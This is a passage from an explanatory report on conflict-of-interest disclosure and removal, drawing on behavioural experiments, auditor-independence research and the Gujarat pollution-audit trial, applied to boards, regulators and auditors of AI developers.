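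Recipients may also misunderstand what they should correct for. Most people think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, but research that Cain reviews suggests the resulting bias is more often unintentional. A director who trusts the chief executive's honesty may therefore see no reason to discount what the executive says. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying.

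In the last study of the 2011 paper, people who received only conflicted advice took it almost at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. People gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser with no conflict. But according to Loewenstein and colleagues, the second opinion helped only under nearly perfect conditions. The recipient had to know which of the two advisers was conflicted, the conflicted advice had to be obviously biased, and both pieces of advice had to arrive together.

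### When disclosure leaves the recipient better off

As the example of the testing firm showed, disclosure helps only if the recipient's discount grows by more than the adviser's exaggeration. The discount must also not grow so much that the recipient overcorrects.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer owns shares in a company that wants to sell the developer computing power. A fair price would be $100 million a year, but the board does not know this. The chief executive recommends paying $110 million. Without disclosure, the board cuts that figure by $2 million out of ordinary caution. The table compares this with two possible outcomes if the chief executive disclosed the shares.

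| | Price the executive recommends | Board's discount | Price the board pays | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | $110 million | $2 million | $108 million | $8 million |
| Disclosure that fails | $120 million | $8 million | $112 million | $12 million |
| Disclosure that succeeds | $112 million | $9 million | $103 million | $3 million |

When disclosure fails, the chief executive expects some scepticism and feels that the board has had fair warning, and so recommends a price $10 million higher than without disclosure. The board increases its discount from $2 million to $8 million, which offsets only $6 million of the rise. The directors may well feel that they drove a hard bargain, but they pay $4 million more than they would have if the conflict had not been disclosed.

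Disclosure succeeds when the finance department has obtained a quote from another supplier. The chief executive knows the directors will see it, so he or she adds only $2 million to the recommendation. The quote also gives the directors another number to start from, so their discount grows by $7 million.

More generally, let r be the overpayment without disclosure, E the extra exaggeration that disclosure causes and D the extra discount. With disclosure, the board overpays by r + E − D. Disclosure brings the price closer to the fair price if D is more than E but less than E + 2r. When the chief executive exaggerates by an extra $2 million, disclosure helps if the extra discount is between $2 million and $18 million. With a larger discount, the board would offer less than $92 million, and the supplier might sell its computing power to a competitor.

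Meeting the condition on average is not enough, because individual boards can still be wrong. Suppose the fair price is $100 million and two boards each receive a recommendation of $120 million. One takes off $5 million and settles on $115 million, while the other takes off $35 million and settles on $85 million. The average is the fair price, but each board is wrong by $15 million. The good average in the coin-jar study hid errors of this kind.

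### Following advice that one distrusts

The condition assumes that recipients act on their doubts. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people often don't. Its first experiment paired 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two lotteries. Lottery A offered clearly better prizes, including a $20 voucher, and 98 percent of people in a trial run without advisers preferred it. Most advisers would win something only if their chooser picked lottery B. Some of these advisers had to disclose this in writing, and the researchers told the rest not to mention it.

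The choosers could see both lists of prizes, so they did not need the adviser's expertise. They chose while the adviser watched. When the adviser recommended B, 53 percent of choosers who did not know about the conflict took B, compared with 81 percent of those to whom the adviser had disclosed it. Choosers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser and were more uncomfortable at the thought of refusing.

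Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. A disclosure meant as a warning ("I gain if you choose B") can sound like a request ("please choose B"), and refusing a request to someone's face is awkward. The effect persisted in a second experiment with a $50 voucher as the top prize, where disclosure raised the share who followed the bad advice from 36 to 82 percent. It also persisted when advisers, but not choosers, knew the identity of a mystery prize in each lottery.

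People may also follow advice they distrust because refusing it would imply that the adviser is corrupt. Loewenstein and colleagues call this insinuation anxiety. If a patient declines to join a drug trial, the doctor will normally assume the patient is cautious or happy with their current drug. Once the doctor has disclosed a payment for recruiting patients, the same refusal can look like an accusation. The lottery experiments measured the wish to help the adviser and a general discomfort about refusing, but did not test this fear separately. Loewenstein and colleagues' evidence for it comes from a role-playing study in which people listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. Those who heard the doctor disclose a financial interest trusted the doctor less, but said they would feel more uncomfortable refusing, for fear of suggesting that the doctor was corrupt.

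### What reduced the pressure

Sah and colleagues tested several ways to make refusal easier. In one experiment, some choosers learned of the conflict from a note in their instructions and were not to discuss it with the adviser. Just over half of them followed the bad advice, compared with 84 percent of those who heard about the conflict from the adviser. Both groups trusted the advice about equally, so social pressure probably explains the difference.

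A further experiment varied the source of the disclosure and whether choosers believed that the adviser knew about it. When the adviser made the disclosure, 92 percent of choosers followed the bad advice. When the disclosure came from a note instead, 72 percent followed the advice if they believed that the adviser knew about the note, and 47 percent did if they believed that the adviser did not.

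The researchers also tried giving choosers privacy or time to reconsider. Some decided after the adviser had left, while others decided in front of the adviser but could change their minds once alone. The table shows how many followed advice to take the worse lottery.

| When the chooser decided | Conflict undisclosed | Conflict disclosed by the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the adviser | 28% | 88% |
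| Same people, after reconsidering alone | 28% | 50% |
| In private from the start | 15% | 59% |

Privacy and time to reconsider both reduced the harm that disclosure did in the experiment, but neither made people who knew about the conflict better off than people who didn't. Among those who decided in private, disclosure still roughly quadrupled the share who took the bad advice. Among those who could reconsider, the remaining gap between 28 and 50 percent was not statistically significant, but each group had only about two dozen choosers.

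### A board facing its chief executive

A boardroom has several of the features that made refusal hard. A chief executive may announce a stake in person, argue for the deal and then watch the directors vote. The directors must keep working with the chief executive, whereas the choosers in Pittsburgh dealt with a stranger. Sah and colleagues expect the pressure to be stronger in a continuing relationship. Giving in may also be easier for directors because they would be spending the company's money rather than their own.

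Insinuation anxiety is probably the greater danger here. Few directors would overpay a supplier out of sympathy for a wealthy executive who owns shares in it. But rejecting a contract just after the chief executive has disclosed a stake in the supplier could look like an accusation of self-dealing, and a board that seems to accuse its chief executive may soon have to replace them. No experiment described here tested this on actual boards. A later section discusses whether such laboratory results apply to experienced overseers.

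The advice may be even more self-interested if other executives present the deal alongside the chief executive. Drawing on earlier research on group behaviour, Cain argues that advisers who see themselves as a group tend to favour one another at the expense of the people they advise.

Directors also have defences that the choosers lacked. They can commission an independent valuation, ask for competing bids and dismiss the chief executive. Sah and colleagues cite two experiments in which disclosure reduced bias, one where recipients could punish a biased adviser and one where the same pairs dealt with each other repeatedly and reputation mattered. But Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied coin-jar advisers with reputations to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse. They add that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.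 A board can make suppliers compete in this way but not its chief executive, because it has only one.

A board could borrow some of the measures that worked in the experiments. The company's lawyer could send the disclosure to directors before the meeting, the chief executive could leave after taking questions, and the directors could vote a few days later. They could also report only the result, so that the chief executive would not learn who had voted against the deal. These steps would take little effort and would let the directors use the chief executive's knowledge of the supplier, which full recusal might not.

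However, boards cannot use the most effective arrangement in the experiments, because it depended on the chooser believing that the adviser did not know about the disclosure. A chief executive who has to report a stake knows that the directors will hear about it. The closest comparison is therefore the group that learned of the conflict from a note the adviser knew about, and 72 percent of that group still took the bad advice.

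### What the researchers recommend

None of these researchers recommends secrecy. Cain writes that it "would be a mistake" to conclude from the coin-jar and house studies that disclosure is generally counterproductive, because two experiments cannot represent every kind of disclosure. He expects disclosure to help people who know how much to discount the advice, such as institutional investors, experienced lawyers and managers in government agencies. He is much less hopeful about patients, small investors and home buyers. Many overseers of AI developers belong to the first group by profession, but they may not know how much a particular stake distorts a particular recommendation.

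The experiments also tested secrecy under unusually favourable conditions. Sah and colleagues suspect that choosers who received no disclosure never considered that the adviser might have a conflict. Regulators and directors who deal with AI developers usually consider that possibility.

Sah and colleagues state that none of them is "opposed to transparency". They recommend that someone other than the adviser disclose conflicts, and that recipients have time to decide elsewhere. But they think disclosure is often insufficient, and would prefer to eliminate conflicts wherever possible or at least give people easier access to unbiased advice. The house study supports this preference. Estimators whose advisers had no conflict earned $1.86 a house, about 50 cents more than those whose advisers had an undisclosed conflict and more than twice as much as those whose advisers had a disclosed one.

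## The case for removing conflicts of interest

Don Moore, who worked on the coin-jar and house studies, argued early on for removing conflicts. In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* (2004), an article for research-ethics boards, he said that "the real problems are the conflicts themselves" and that people should look more at eliminating them.

On this view, disclosure is at best a first step. Many of the advisers in those studies knew they were exaggerating, but the argument for removing conflicts rests mostly on cases where people do not know their judgement is biased.

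### Bias that people do not notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that deliberate corruption among auditors is probably the exception and unconscious bias far more common. People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and examine contrary evidence more harshly. Small concessions then build on one another. An auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. A year later the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will correct it, and by the fourth the auditor and client are both hiding what they did. Moore and colleagues hypothesize that this is how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, but they did not test the hypothesis on that case.

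In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether auditors favour whoever hires them. In the study, 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms judged five difficult cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that an outside investor had hired them. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 percent of the time and the second group 21 percent. The difference was modest, but no money was at stake, and the auditors were on their guard because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen and the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias.

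A second experiment tested whether people can put a partisan role aside. In groups of four, participants played the buyer and seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. After advising their side, the agents privately estimated the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. It made no significant difference whether agents earned a flat fee, shared in their side's gains or hoped for more work from the same person.

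The buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. Even an honest disclosure of their bias would have misled anyone who relied on it. The agents may have repeated in private roughly what they had said in public, just to be consistent, but real advisers also have past statements to defend.

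### What each remedy removes, leaves and costs

Divestment is the most complete remedy for a financial stake. An official who sells shares in an AI developer no longer gains when a rule is weakened, but may still have friends at the company or hope to work there. The official also has to pay tax on any profit from the sale and give up future growth, which could be most of the value of shares in a young AI company.

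A blind trust lets an official avoid selling shares immediately, but an official who puts $5 million of one developer's shares into a trust knows what is in it until the trustee sells them. If the company is private and the trustee cannot find a buyer, the trust may never become blind. Blind trusts suit people with many listed investments much better than founders with one large holding. Owners must also pay fees and give up control of their investments.

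Recusal leaves the conflicting interest in place, and often the person with the conflict decides whether to step aside. In 2004 Justice Antonin Scalia refused to withdraw from a Supreme Court case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, an old friend with whom he had recently gone duck hunting. Scalia scoffed at the idea that a justice could be "bought so cheap". Moore and colleagues reply that Scalia's being unaware of any influence does not show that there was none. Recusal can also fail when the people left to decide report to the person who left. If a chief executive owns shares in a supplier, for example, subordinates still know that after the chief executive leaves the room. The group also loses the recused person's knowledge.

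Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between an overseer and a company it oversees. They are meant to deter auditors from being lenient in the hope of a job with the client. Staff moved between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for example. A short wait may not deter someone who expects a very generous offer, and no wait undoes existing loyalties. Moore and colleagues would forbid everyone involved in an audit from taking a job with the client. This ban would make auditing less attractive as a career, especially in a field where the audited companies are among the main employers.

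A ban on dual roles stops a firm from auditing a company while also selling it other services. By 1999, the largest accounting firms earned 66 percent of their revenue from such services. In 2000, the SEC proposed barring auditors from selling many of them to the companies they audit. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, objected in a letter that Arthur Andersen's double role was valuable to investors, but Andersen's lead audit partner at Enron had written the letter. Forty-six members of Congress also objected, and the SEC settled for requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work. It is uncertain whether a ban would have prevented the Enron and WorldCom scandals that followed, because researchers disagree about whether consulting fees bias audits. Even under a ban, the client still pays for the audit and can switch to another firm.

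Having someone independent of management choose and pay the auditor addresses that last problem. Moore and colleagues propose that the board's audit committee, rather than management, hire the auditor for a fixed term of perhaps five years. The company could not dismiss the auditor during the term and would have to change firms when it ended. They also describe a scheme by the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen, in which companies would insure themselves against lawsuits over inaccurate accounts and the insurers would hire the auditors. The insurers would have a reason to want errors found because they would pay for the resulting lawsuits.

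A drawback of changing firms is that the new auditor must learn the client's business, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that studies disagree about whether changing makes audits better or worse. They also propose that auditors form their own assessment instead of just approving the client's, but support for this is weak. In the 2010 experiment, auditors who worked out their own figures before seeing the company's were no less likely to approve the company's figures.

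### The Gujarat experiment

The best field evidence on having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the plants chose and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for some plants and not others (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

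Everyone already knew about the conflict of interest, so nobody needed to disclose it. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but properly measuring a typical textile plant's pollution cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator responded by largely ignoring the reports. It had discounted them about as far as it could, and it still did not know which plants were breaking the law.

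The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
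- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

To compare the two systems, the researchers also had the colleges check some plants under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that the colleges found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
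| Readings truly within the limit, about six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated drop. Limiting the influence of the highest readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

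The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely ordered closures or cut off utilities for small violations, but it did so in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour where a serious penalty was likely.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but every plant in the new system got it at the same time. The researchers doubt that higher fees would have done much without the checks, since auditors could have kept the extra money and reported as before. They estimate the costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, and call both figures tentative.

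The old system barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Moore and colleagues expected rotation to make auditors care more about their reputations, since they would regularly need new clients. It probably did in Gujarat, but auditors won clients by being known for leniency. Rotation therefore does little if companies still choose their next auditor.

The Gujarat experiment offers less support for the argument from unintended bias, because the misreporting there looks deliberate. Readings clustered just under a legal limit, and the auditors were paid too little to cover the cost of taking them. The experiment shows that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can correct this kind of misreporting. The evidence that well-meaning people stay biased comes mainly from laboratory studies.

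An AI regulator could copy much of the Gujarat design, but it would need enough qualified evaluators to assign at random. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms to draw on. The regulator would also need agreement on what to test and a second team with enough access to repeat some of the tests. Repeating a test of a model's tendency to deceive users is harder than repeating a pollution measurement.

### Objections and replies

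The people who best understand advanced AI often have a stake in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside assessment of the leading developers, notes that many experts hold shares in these companies. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, writes that overseers with no financial interest may know less than insiders and so miss dangers that someone with a conflict would have caught. Defenders of removing conflicts can answer that these experts may still give evidence without making the decision. Changing who pays an evaluator also removes a conflict without excluding anyone, and in Gujarat it produced better reports from the same firms.

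Strict rules may also lead good candidates to refuse the job. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the new system needed because it paid well. Good pay is less likely to attract enough candidates in AI, where an engineer may hold shares worth many times a regulator's salary. Rules could cover only the companies that the person would oversee, but an official responsible for AI policy in general would oversee nearly all AI companies.

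Owners of private shares often cannot sell them without the company's permission, which is a good reason not to demand an immediate sale. But it does not justify letting them take part in decisions about the company in the meantime. An evaluator who needs a developer's permission to sell has one more reason to stay on good terms with it, so recusal matters more when divestment is impossible.

Companies deliberately give executives shares so that they will profit when the company does well. An AI developer's chief executive who owns shares in it has a reason to bargain hard with its suppliers, while owning shares in a supplier creates the opposite incentive. A rule can allow shares in the developer and forbid shares in its suppliers. But shares in the developer align the executive with its shareholders, who may not want a model delayed when the public does. Moore and colleagues also point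 out that stock options encourage managers to raise the share price in the short term, even if this harms the company in the long term.

Limiting financial stakes is a possible compromise, as OpenAI once did by capping its investors' and employees' returns. Weiss doubts that caps work well, because investors can profit in other ways, such as through business deals with the company. Caps might even make owners less willing to accept losses now for the sake of safety, because owners would receive less of any later gain.

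The hardest objection to answer comes from research by supporters of removal. In a third experiment by Moore and colleagues, every agent earned the same flat fee and some never met the person they worked for, yet the agents' private estimates still favoured their own side. Selling shares would not have removed this bias. A ban on dual roles would address this kind of loyalty, and recusal can address friendships, but neither removes ambition or a sincere belief that AI must advance quickly. Moore and colleagues accept that eliminating every conflict would be "prohibitively costly", and they aim to remove only the worst.

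### Why removal still needs disclosure

In their statement to the SEC, *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein called eliminating conflicts "the only way" to solve the problem of biased audits. They thought publicising conflicts was unlikely to work because the public underestimates the bias. But their opening example shows that a ban alone does not ensure compliance. Partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers regularly held investments in companies the firm audited, although the rules plainly forbade it. Few of them sold, even after being warned that regulators would examine their holdings.

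An overseer has to learn of a stake and then check the owner's later holdings to confirm that it was sold. Recusal requires even more information, because somebody must compare the stake with each new decision. Exceptions need disclosure too, as in the dispute over Sacks's waiver.

Both sides want disclosure, but they disagree about whether it is enough on its own. When the SEC retreated in 2000, disclosure displaced a stronger rule. Disclosure is usually easier to pass than a rule that removes conflicts, because the costs of removal fall on a few well-organised firms while the benefits are spread thinly across many people. *How can we prevent another Enron or worse* (Moore and Bazerman, 2012) reports that when US audit regulators held hearings on making companies change auditors, most of the investors who stood to benefit did not attend.

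### Proposals for AI

Recent proposals for AI combine removing conflicts with disclosing them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the lead auditor hold no shares directly in the company under audit, while other team members need only disclose theirs. This puts the strictest rule on the person with the most influence and keeps scarce experts available. If bias is mostly unintended, though, a team member who discloses shares may still slant the technical findings the lead auditor depends on.

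Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that corporate law require AI startups to have a board safety committee. This would make particular directors responsible for safety, but it would remove a conflict of interest only if those directors had no stake of their own.

Interest in outside audits is also growing. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls for "truly independent verification" to strengthen the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. The Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. If developers choose and pay these auditors, as companies choose and pay their accountants, AI auditing will begin with the arrangement that Moore, Bazerman and Loewenstein have spent years trying to change.

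## Can recipients correct for a disclosed conflict?

As long as AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators, overseers will have to rely on reports they know are conflicted. Disclosure can inform them only if they discount those reports in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. The rational recipient of economic theory knows exactly how biased an adviser is, while the students who guessed the value of coin jars had little idea. Researchers have also tested home buyers, patients, investors, doctors and scientific reviewers, who fall between these extremes. Some people ignored a disclosed conflict, some discounted the advice too little, and some came to distrust good advice along with bad.

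### Home buyers and mortgage brokers

In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed requiring mortgage brokers to disclose what lenders paid them. A lender pays a broker more for arranging a loan at a higher interest rate. The broker can pass this money on by lowering the borrower's upfront costs, but the department worried that brokers were keeping it.

In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, a study for the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, Lacko and Pappalardo (2004) tested the idea on about 500 people who had recently taken out mortgages. They randomly divided these people into five groups of 103 or 104 and showed everyone the costs of two imaginary loans, one from a broker and one direct from a lender, without labeling which was which. Three of the groups also saw a version of the disclosure,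 which appeared only on the broker's loan. Each person compared the loans twice, once when the broker's loan was cheaper and once when both cost the same.

| | Broker's pay not disclosed | Broker's pay disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified the cheaper loan | about 90% | 63–72% |
| Would choose the cheaper loan | 85–94% | 60–70% |
| Would choose the more expensive loan | 0–3% | 16–27% |
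| Recognised that two loans cost the same | 95–99% | 49–57% |
| Had no preference when the loans cost the same | 78–83% | 25–30% |

The forms already stated what each loan would cost, so the broker's pay should not have changed anyone's answer. Many people seem to have treated that pay as an extra charge. When the two loans cost the same, most of the people who got this wrong thought the direct lender's loan was cheaper. The lender might have earned just as much from its own loan, but the proposal did not require lenders to disclose their earnings.

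Lacko and Pappalardo used simplified forms, so people were more likely to notice the disclosure than they would be in a real stack of mortgage papers. The experiment shows that disclosure can distract people from good information they already have, but it involved no advice, so it does not test whether disclosure helps them see through a biased recommendation. Lacko and Pappalardo concluded that borrowers would benefit more from a clear statement of the loan's costs and encouragement to compare lenders.

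### Patients and their doctors

In a randomized trial, telling patients about their own doctors' industry payments increased their knowledge of the payments but did not significantly change their trust in the doctor or the hospital. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which involved 1,903 patients at the outpatient clinics of a large US academic hospital. All had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year, and some received a letter disclosing this. It made no difference whether the letter presented industry ties as a risk or as a benefit.

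The main weakness is that trust only roughly predicts what patients do. A patient might trust a doctor in general and still ask harder questions about one expensive prescription. Even so, Rose and colleagues concluded that disclosure works as an educational tool but should not be relied on to make patients account for bias.

Disclosure may also have lowered trust in doctors who had taken no payments, which is almost the opposite problem. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires US drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors for publication. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* compared changes in trust over time among 1,388 adults in a national survey. Publication was associated with lower trust in people's own doctors, whether or not they knew that their doctors had received payments. The study was not randomized, so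 something else could have lowered trust in the same period.

Few patients could have corrected more precisely, because few knew what their own doctors had received. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) cites a study in which only 8 percent of participants managed to find their own doctor on a public website listing the payments.

Disclosure can even make an adviser more persuasive. Sah and other researchers analysed more than 250 consultations in which surgeons told men that they had early prostate cancer, which doctors can treat with surgery or radiation. Some surgeons volunteered that, as surgeons, they were biased towards surgery. Six months later, 71 percent of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26 percent of the other surgeons' patients, although the two groups' preferences had not differed significantly beforehand.

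In a randomized follow-up, about 450 men watched an actor play the surgeon. The disclosure raised the share choosing surgery only from 65 to 74 percent, so much of the gap in real consultations probably had other causes. Men who heard the disclosure had more confidence in the surgeon's expertise. They apparently took "I'm a surgeon" as a qualification and paid less attention to the accompanying warning.

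### Small and large investors

Stock analysts publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. Favourable recommendations bring in trading commissions and keep the company's managers willing to talk to the analyst. Some analysts work for a bank that underwrites the company's shares, which means it helps sell them to investors. These "affiliated" analysts have another reason to be positive.

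In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004, later published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*), Malmendier and Shanthikumar matched about 174,000 analyst recommendations from 1993 to 2002 with trading on the New York Stock Exchange. They attributed trades under $20,000 to individuals and trades over $50,000 to institutions such as pension funds. Then they checked whether buyers or sellers started unusually many trades just after each recommendation. The table shows the reactions to unaffiliated analysts.

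| Recommendation | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Buy, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No significant reaction | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No significant reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sell | Sell |

Large investors in effect moved each favourable or neutral recommendation down a level, which was sensible because fewer than 5 percent of recommendations were to sell. These investors discounted favourable recommendations from affiliated analysts even further. Small investors took recommendations literally, whether or not the analyst was affiliated. A portfolio that followed affiliated analysts' recommendations to the letter fell 17.8 percent behind the market within a year, compared with 4.5 percent for one that followed unaffiliated analysts.

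Small investors may not have known which analysts were affiliated. The information was public, but they had to look for it, so this study is more about available information than about disclosure that comes with the advice. Malmendier and Shanthikumar argue that ignorance of affiliation cannot fully explain small investors' behavior. Anyone who followed recommendations could have noticed that analysts almost never said "sell". Small investors also showed no preference for analysts at firms that never underwrote shares, even though these analysts were relatively easy to identify.

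Trade size is an imperfect guide to who is trading, since an institution can split a large order into small ones. Large investors may also have had better information, not just better judgement. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) cites earlier evidence that analysts give useful information to fund managers through social networks while issuing overly optimistic recommendations to the public. A fund manager who has heard an analyst's real opinion does not need to work out how much to discount the published one.

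Scepticism did not make the recommendations profitable either. Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested a portfolio that bought only on "strong buy" and sold on every other recommendation. It still lagged the market by 3.9 percent when it followed affiliated analysts and by 2.5 percent when it followed the others. Discounting the recommendations avoided most of the loss from affiliated advice, but it could not supply any information the analysts had left out.

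### Doctors reading drug trials

Doctors who read medical research have more training than most investors, and they can examine a study's methods themselves. In 2012 Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 US internists short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each doctor read three summaries, which varied in the rigour of the trial. Some summaries named a drug company as the funder, some named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and some named no funder.

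The doctors recognised the differences in rigour, but they discounted industry-funded trials at every level of rigour. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were half as willing to prescribe a drug tested in an industry-funded trial as one tested in an NIH-funded trial.

Commentators disagree about whether this was a mistake. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues worried that doctors would ignore large, well-designed trials, and thought that a trial's rigour should matter more than its funder. But readers cannot detect every flaw from a published summary, because a company may withhold data, leave unfavourable trials unpublished or hire a ghostwriter. The Incidental Economist argues that if these problems are more common in industry-funded research, it is rational to trust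 that research less, although nobody knows precisely how much less.

The same article gives a small example of the difficulty. Three of the nine researchers on the Kesselheim study had themselves received money from drug companies or their trade association. A reader who wanted to correct for this would have to decide whether the money had made the researchers more sympathetic to industry trials, and by how much. The article's author decided not to correct for it.

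A bigger weakness of the study is that the doctors knew what it was about. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that they had been told the trials were imaginary and that the researchers were studying the effect of funding disclosures. They could therefore have guessed that a careful doctor was supposed to distrust the drug company.

When researchers hid their purpose, the effect disappeared. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent Dutch psychiatrists one summary each of an invented antipsychotic trial and said only that they wanted to know how psychiatrists evaluate research. Of the 395 who completed the survey, those whose summary disclosed industry funding rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, and the others rated it at 4.76, a difference that was not significant. *Reporting funding source or conflict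 of interest in abstracts*, a randomized study of general practitioners, also found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a trial's conclusions.

When asked afterwards, the psychiatrists strongly agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results, with an average score of 8 out of 10. They also rated trials as less credible when the new drug did well. But they did not apply their general suspicion of industry to the summary in front of them. Some may have overlooked the disclosure, though a busy doctor might easily do the same. Also, fewer than half of those who opened the invitation finished the survey.

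### Scientific reviewers

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports the best test of expert readers. The study randomized 838 reviewers who assessed 1,480 manuscripts for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 2014 and 2018. Some reviewers received the authors' full conflict-of-interest disclosures by email within a day of receiving the manuscript, while others reviewed the same manuscript without them. The reviewers did not know the authors' names.

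For manuscripts whose authors had a conflict, reviewers who saw the disclosures gave an average overall score of 2.96 out of 5, compared with 2.85 from reviewers who did not. A discount for the conflict would have lowered scores, but they were slightly higher with disclosure, and the difference was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to +0.26 points). Editors at the journal had previously said that a difference of 0.4 points would typically change their decision, so the study comes close to ruling out a discount large enough to do so.

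Most of the reviewers who saw the disclosures remembered them. Reviewers considered conflicts important and strongly believed they could correct for them. But when the researchers asked 221 reviewers who had seen the disclosures whether these had affected their written comments, 81 percent answered "not at all".

A reviewer who checked the methods, found nothing wrong and left the score unchanged might have been right. Only 115 of the 525 conflicted manuscripts reported commercial funding, and other funding, such as a government grant, may call for no correction. Scores did not fall for the commercially funded manuscripts either, but there were too few of them for a reliable test. The researchers also had no independent measure of which papers were biased, so they could not tell which scores should have fallen.

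John and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that nobody had told the reviewers how to respond to a disclosure. A reviewer who learns that an author consults for a drug company could recommend rejection, examine the statistics more closely or ask for another expert's opinion. The journal gave no guidance, and the profession has not agreed on any.

Experts do seem to discount conflicted research in some other settings. Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023), in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, found that when a change in a journal's policy led an author to disclose a conflict, other researchers cited that author's earlier work less. They focused on policy changes since papers with disclosed conflicts receive more citations than others, probably because drug companies seek out better researchers. According to Barrios and colleagues, experts who select important studies for family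 doctors were also 7 to 16.5 percent less likely to choose papers with disclosed conflicts.

This evidence comes from real decisions, but a fall in citations does not show that readers discounted the papers by the right amount. Readers may also find it easier to skip a conflicted paper when they have many others to choose from, whereas a reviewer has to score the one manuscript they are given.

### How experts set the discount

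Barrios and colleagues surveyed leading economists, other economists and 1,500 US adults. Respondents rated how much they believed the findings of several hypothetical papers, then learned of a conflict of interest and reported how much it changed their trust. For the economics papers, trust fell by 34 percent among the public, 29 percent among other economists and 25 percent among leading economists. For a drug trial and a chemical test, trust fell by 42 to 44 percent in all three groups.

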